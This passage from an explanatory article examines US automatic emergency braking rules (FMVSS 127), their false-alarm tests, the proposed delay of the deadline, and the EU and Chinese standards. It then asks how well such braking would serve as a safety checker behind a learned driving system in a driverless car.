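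Two tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 kilometres an hour over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart in the other. AEB must add less than 0.25 *g* (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to whatever braking the driver applies. The tests are sensible but cover a small part of what can cause a false alarm. The rule also excludes rain, fog, a low sun ahead and any bridge or sign over the road from the tests, so a system that braked for every bridge could pass.

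Carmakers objected to the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that John Bozzella, president of the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In November 2024 NHTSA corrected some details and refused the carmakers' other requests. The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

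On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. It said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The proposal keeps the requirement to avoid contact, but asks for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking. Until NHTSA adopts the proposal, the 2029 deadline remains law. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that found the delay "particularly confounding" because the same department is speeding up the approval of automated cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

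Other countries started earlier with less demanding rules. The European Union has required AEB in new cars since July 2024, according to newmobility.news' *China mandates automatic emergency braking, four years after Europe* (2026). The main international standard, UN Regulation 152, allows the car to hit the target at a limited speed in its faster tests, so a system that starts braking late can still comply.

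China's first mandatory standard draws on the UN regulation. SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* reports that the standard takes effect for new types of passenger car in January 2028 and for existing types a year later. Cars will have to respond to vehicles at 10 to 80 kilometres an hour, and to pedestrians and cyclists at 20 to 60. Requirements for motorcycles and similar vehicles follow by 2030. The standard raises the number of tests for false alarms from two to five.

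### A learned driver in the human's place

The 49% reduction is an estimate of how often AEB prevents crashes caused by human mistakes, and a learned driver makes different mistakes. The stated purpose of FMVSS 127 is to reduce harm from crashes in which drivers do not brake, or do not brake enough. Distraction is a common reason for this, and a distracted driver may miss a car in plain view in good weather, which is when AEB works best.

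Suppose that 80% of human drivers' front-to-rear crashes happen in easy conditions, where AEB prevents 60% of them. The other 20% happen in conditions that are hard for sensors, where AEB prevents only 5%. Overall, it prevents 49% of these crashes. If the same AEB backed up a learned driver that never gets distracted, and only 10% of that driver's crashes happened in easy conditions, AEB would prevent only about 10% of all the driver's crashes. These shares are invented, but Terrosi and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulation.

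AEB might use the same camera as the learned driver, which could reduce the benefit further. A person's eyes, by contrast, have little in common with a car's radar.

Some of the measured benefit may also come from the warning. A driver who looks up when it sounds can steer, or brake earlier than AEB would. A learned driving function doesn't benefit from a warning unless engineers give it a way to use one, such as the second proposal in Synergistic Simplex.

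Even if the full 49% reduction carried over, a checker would only halve the number of crashes of this one type. That is a large benefit for a cheap addition to a human-driven car, but a developer who wants to justify an unverified network needs a far larger reduction. Mobileye's target, for example, is a thousand times better than human driving.

A human driver also limits the damage from AEB's errors, because a driver who knows the road is clear can press the accelerator to cancel the braking. A passenger in a driverless car may have no pedal. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA is removing one of the rules that still require such controls. Engineers could let the learned driver cancel the braking, but a learned driver that had missed a truck could then cancel braking that was needed.

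A warning light also depends on a driver to act on it. FMVSS 127 requires AEB to detect its own malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and to notify the driver, who can then drive more carefully. A car without a driver has to respond to the fault itself, for instance by slowing down or pulling over.

A learned driver is in one respect easier to supervise than a person. AEB brakes late because it cannot predict whether the human is about to steer, but many learned drivers output their planned path, which a checker can inspect. If the path leads straight into a stationary car, the checker can brake at 1.4 seconds, or much earlier and more gently, without interrupting a planned swerve. The car can also record its sensor data around every intervention, which would settle disputes like those between Honda's customers and their dealers.

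A carmaker loses this advantage if it leaves a standard AEB system running behind the learned driver, because that system does not receive the planned path and may brake in the middle of a swerve. On a dry road, tyres can provide about 10 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction. The swerve in the earlier example needs 7 sideways, which leaves about 7 for braking because the two act at right angles. If AEB tries to brake at 9, the car cannot do both and may fail to clear the obstacle. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had avoided a different kind of conflict by disabling the Volvo's AEB.

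Those simulations tested AEB against one particular failure of an automated car and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. To find out how much AEB adds in general, a developer could run it in a fleet of supervised automated cars without letting it brake, and record each time it would have done so. The developer could then check the cases in which the learned driver was about to hit something and the human supervisor stepped in. If AEB would have braked in time in most of them, it would be worth having as a backstop. If it would not have braked in most of them, its record with human drivers would be a poor guide to how much it can help a learned one.
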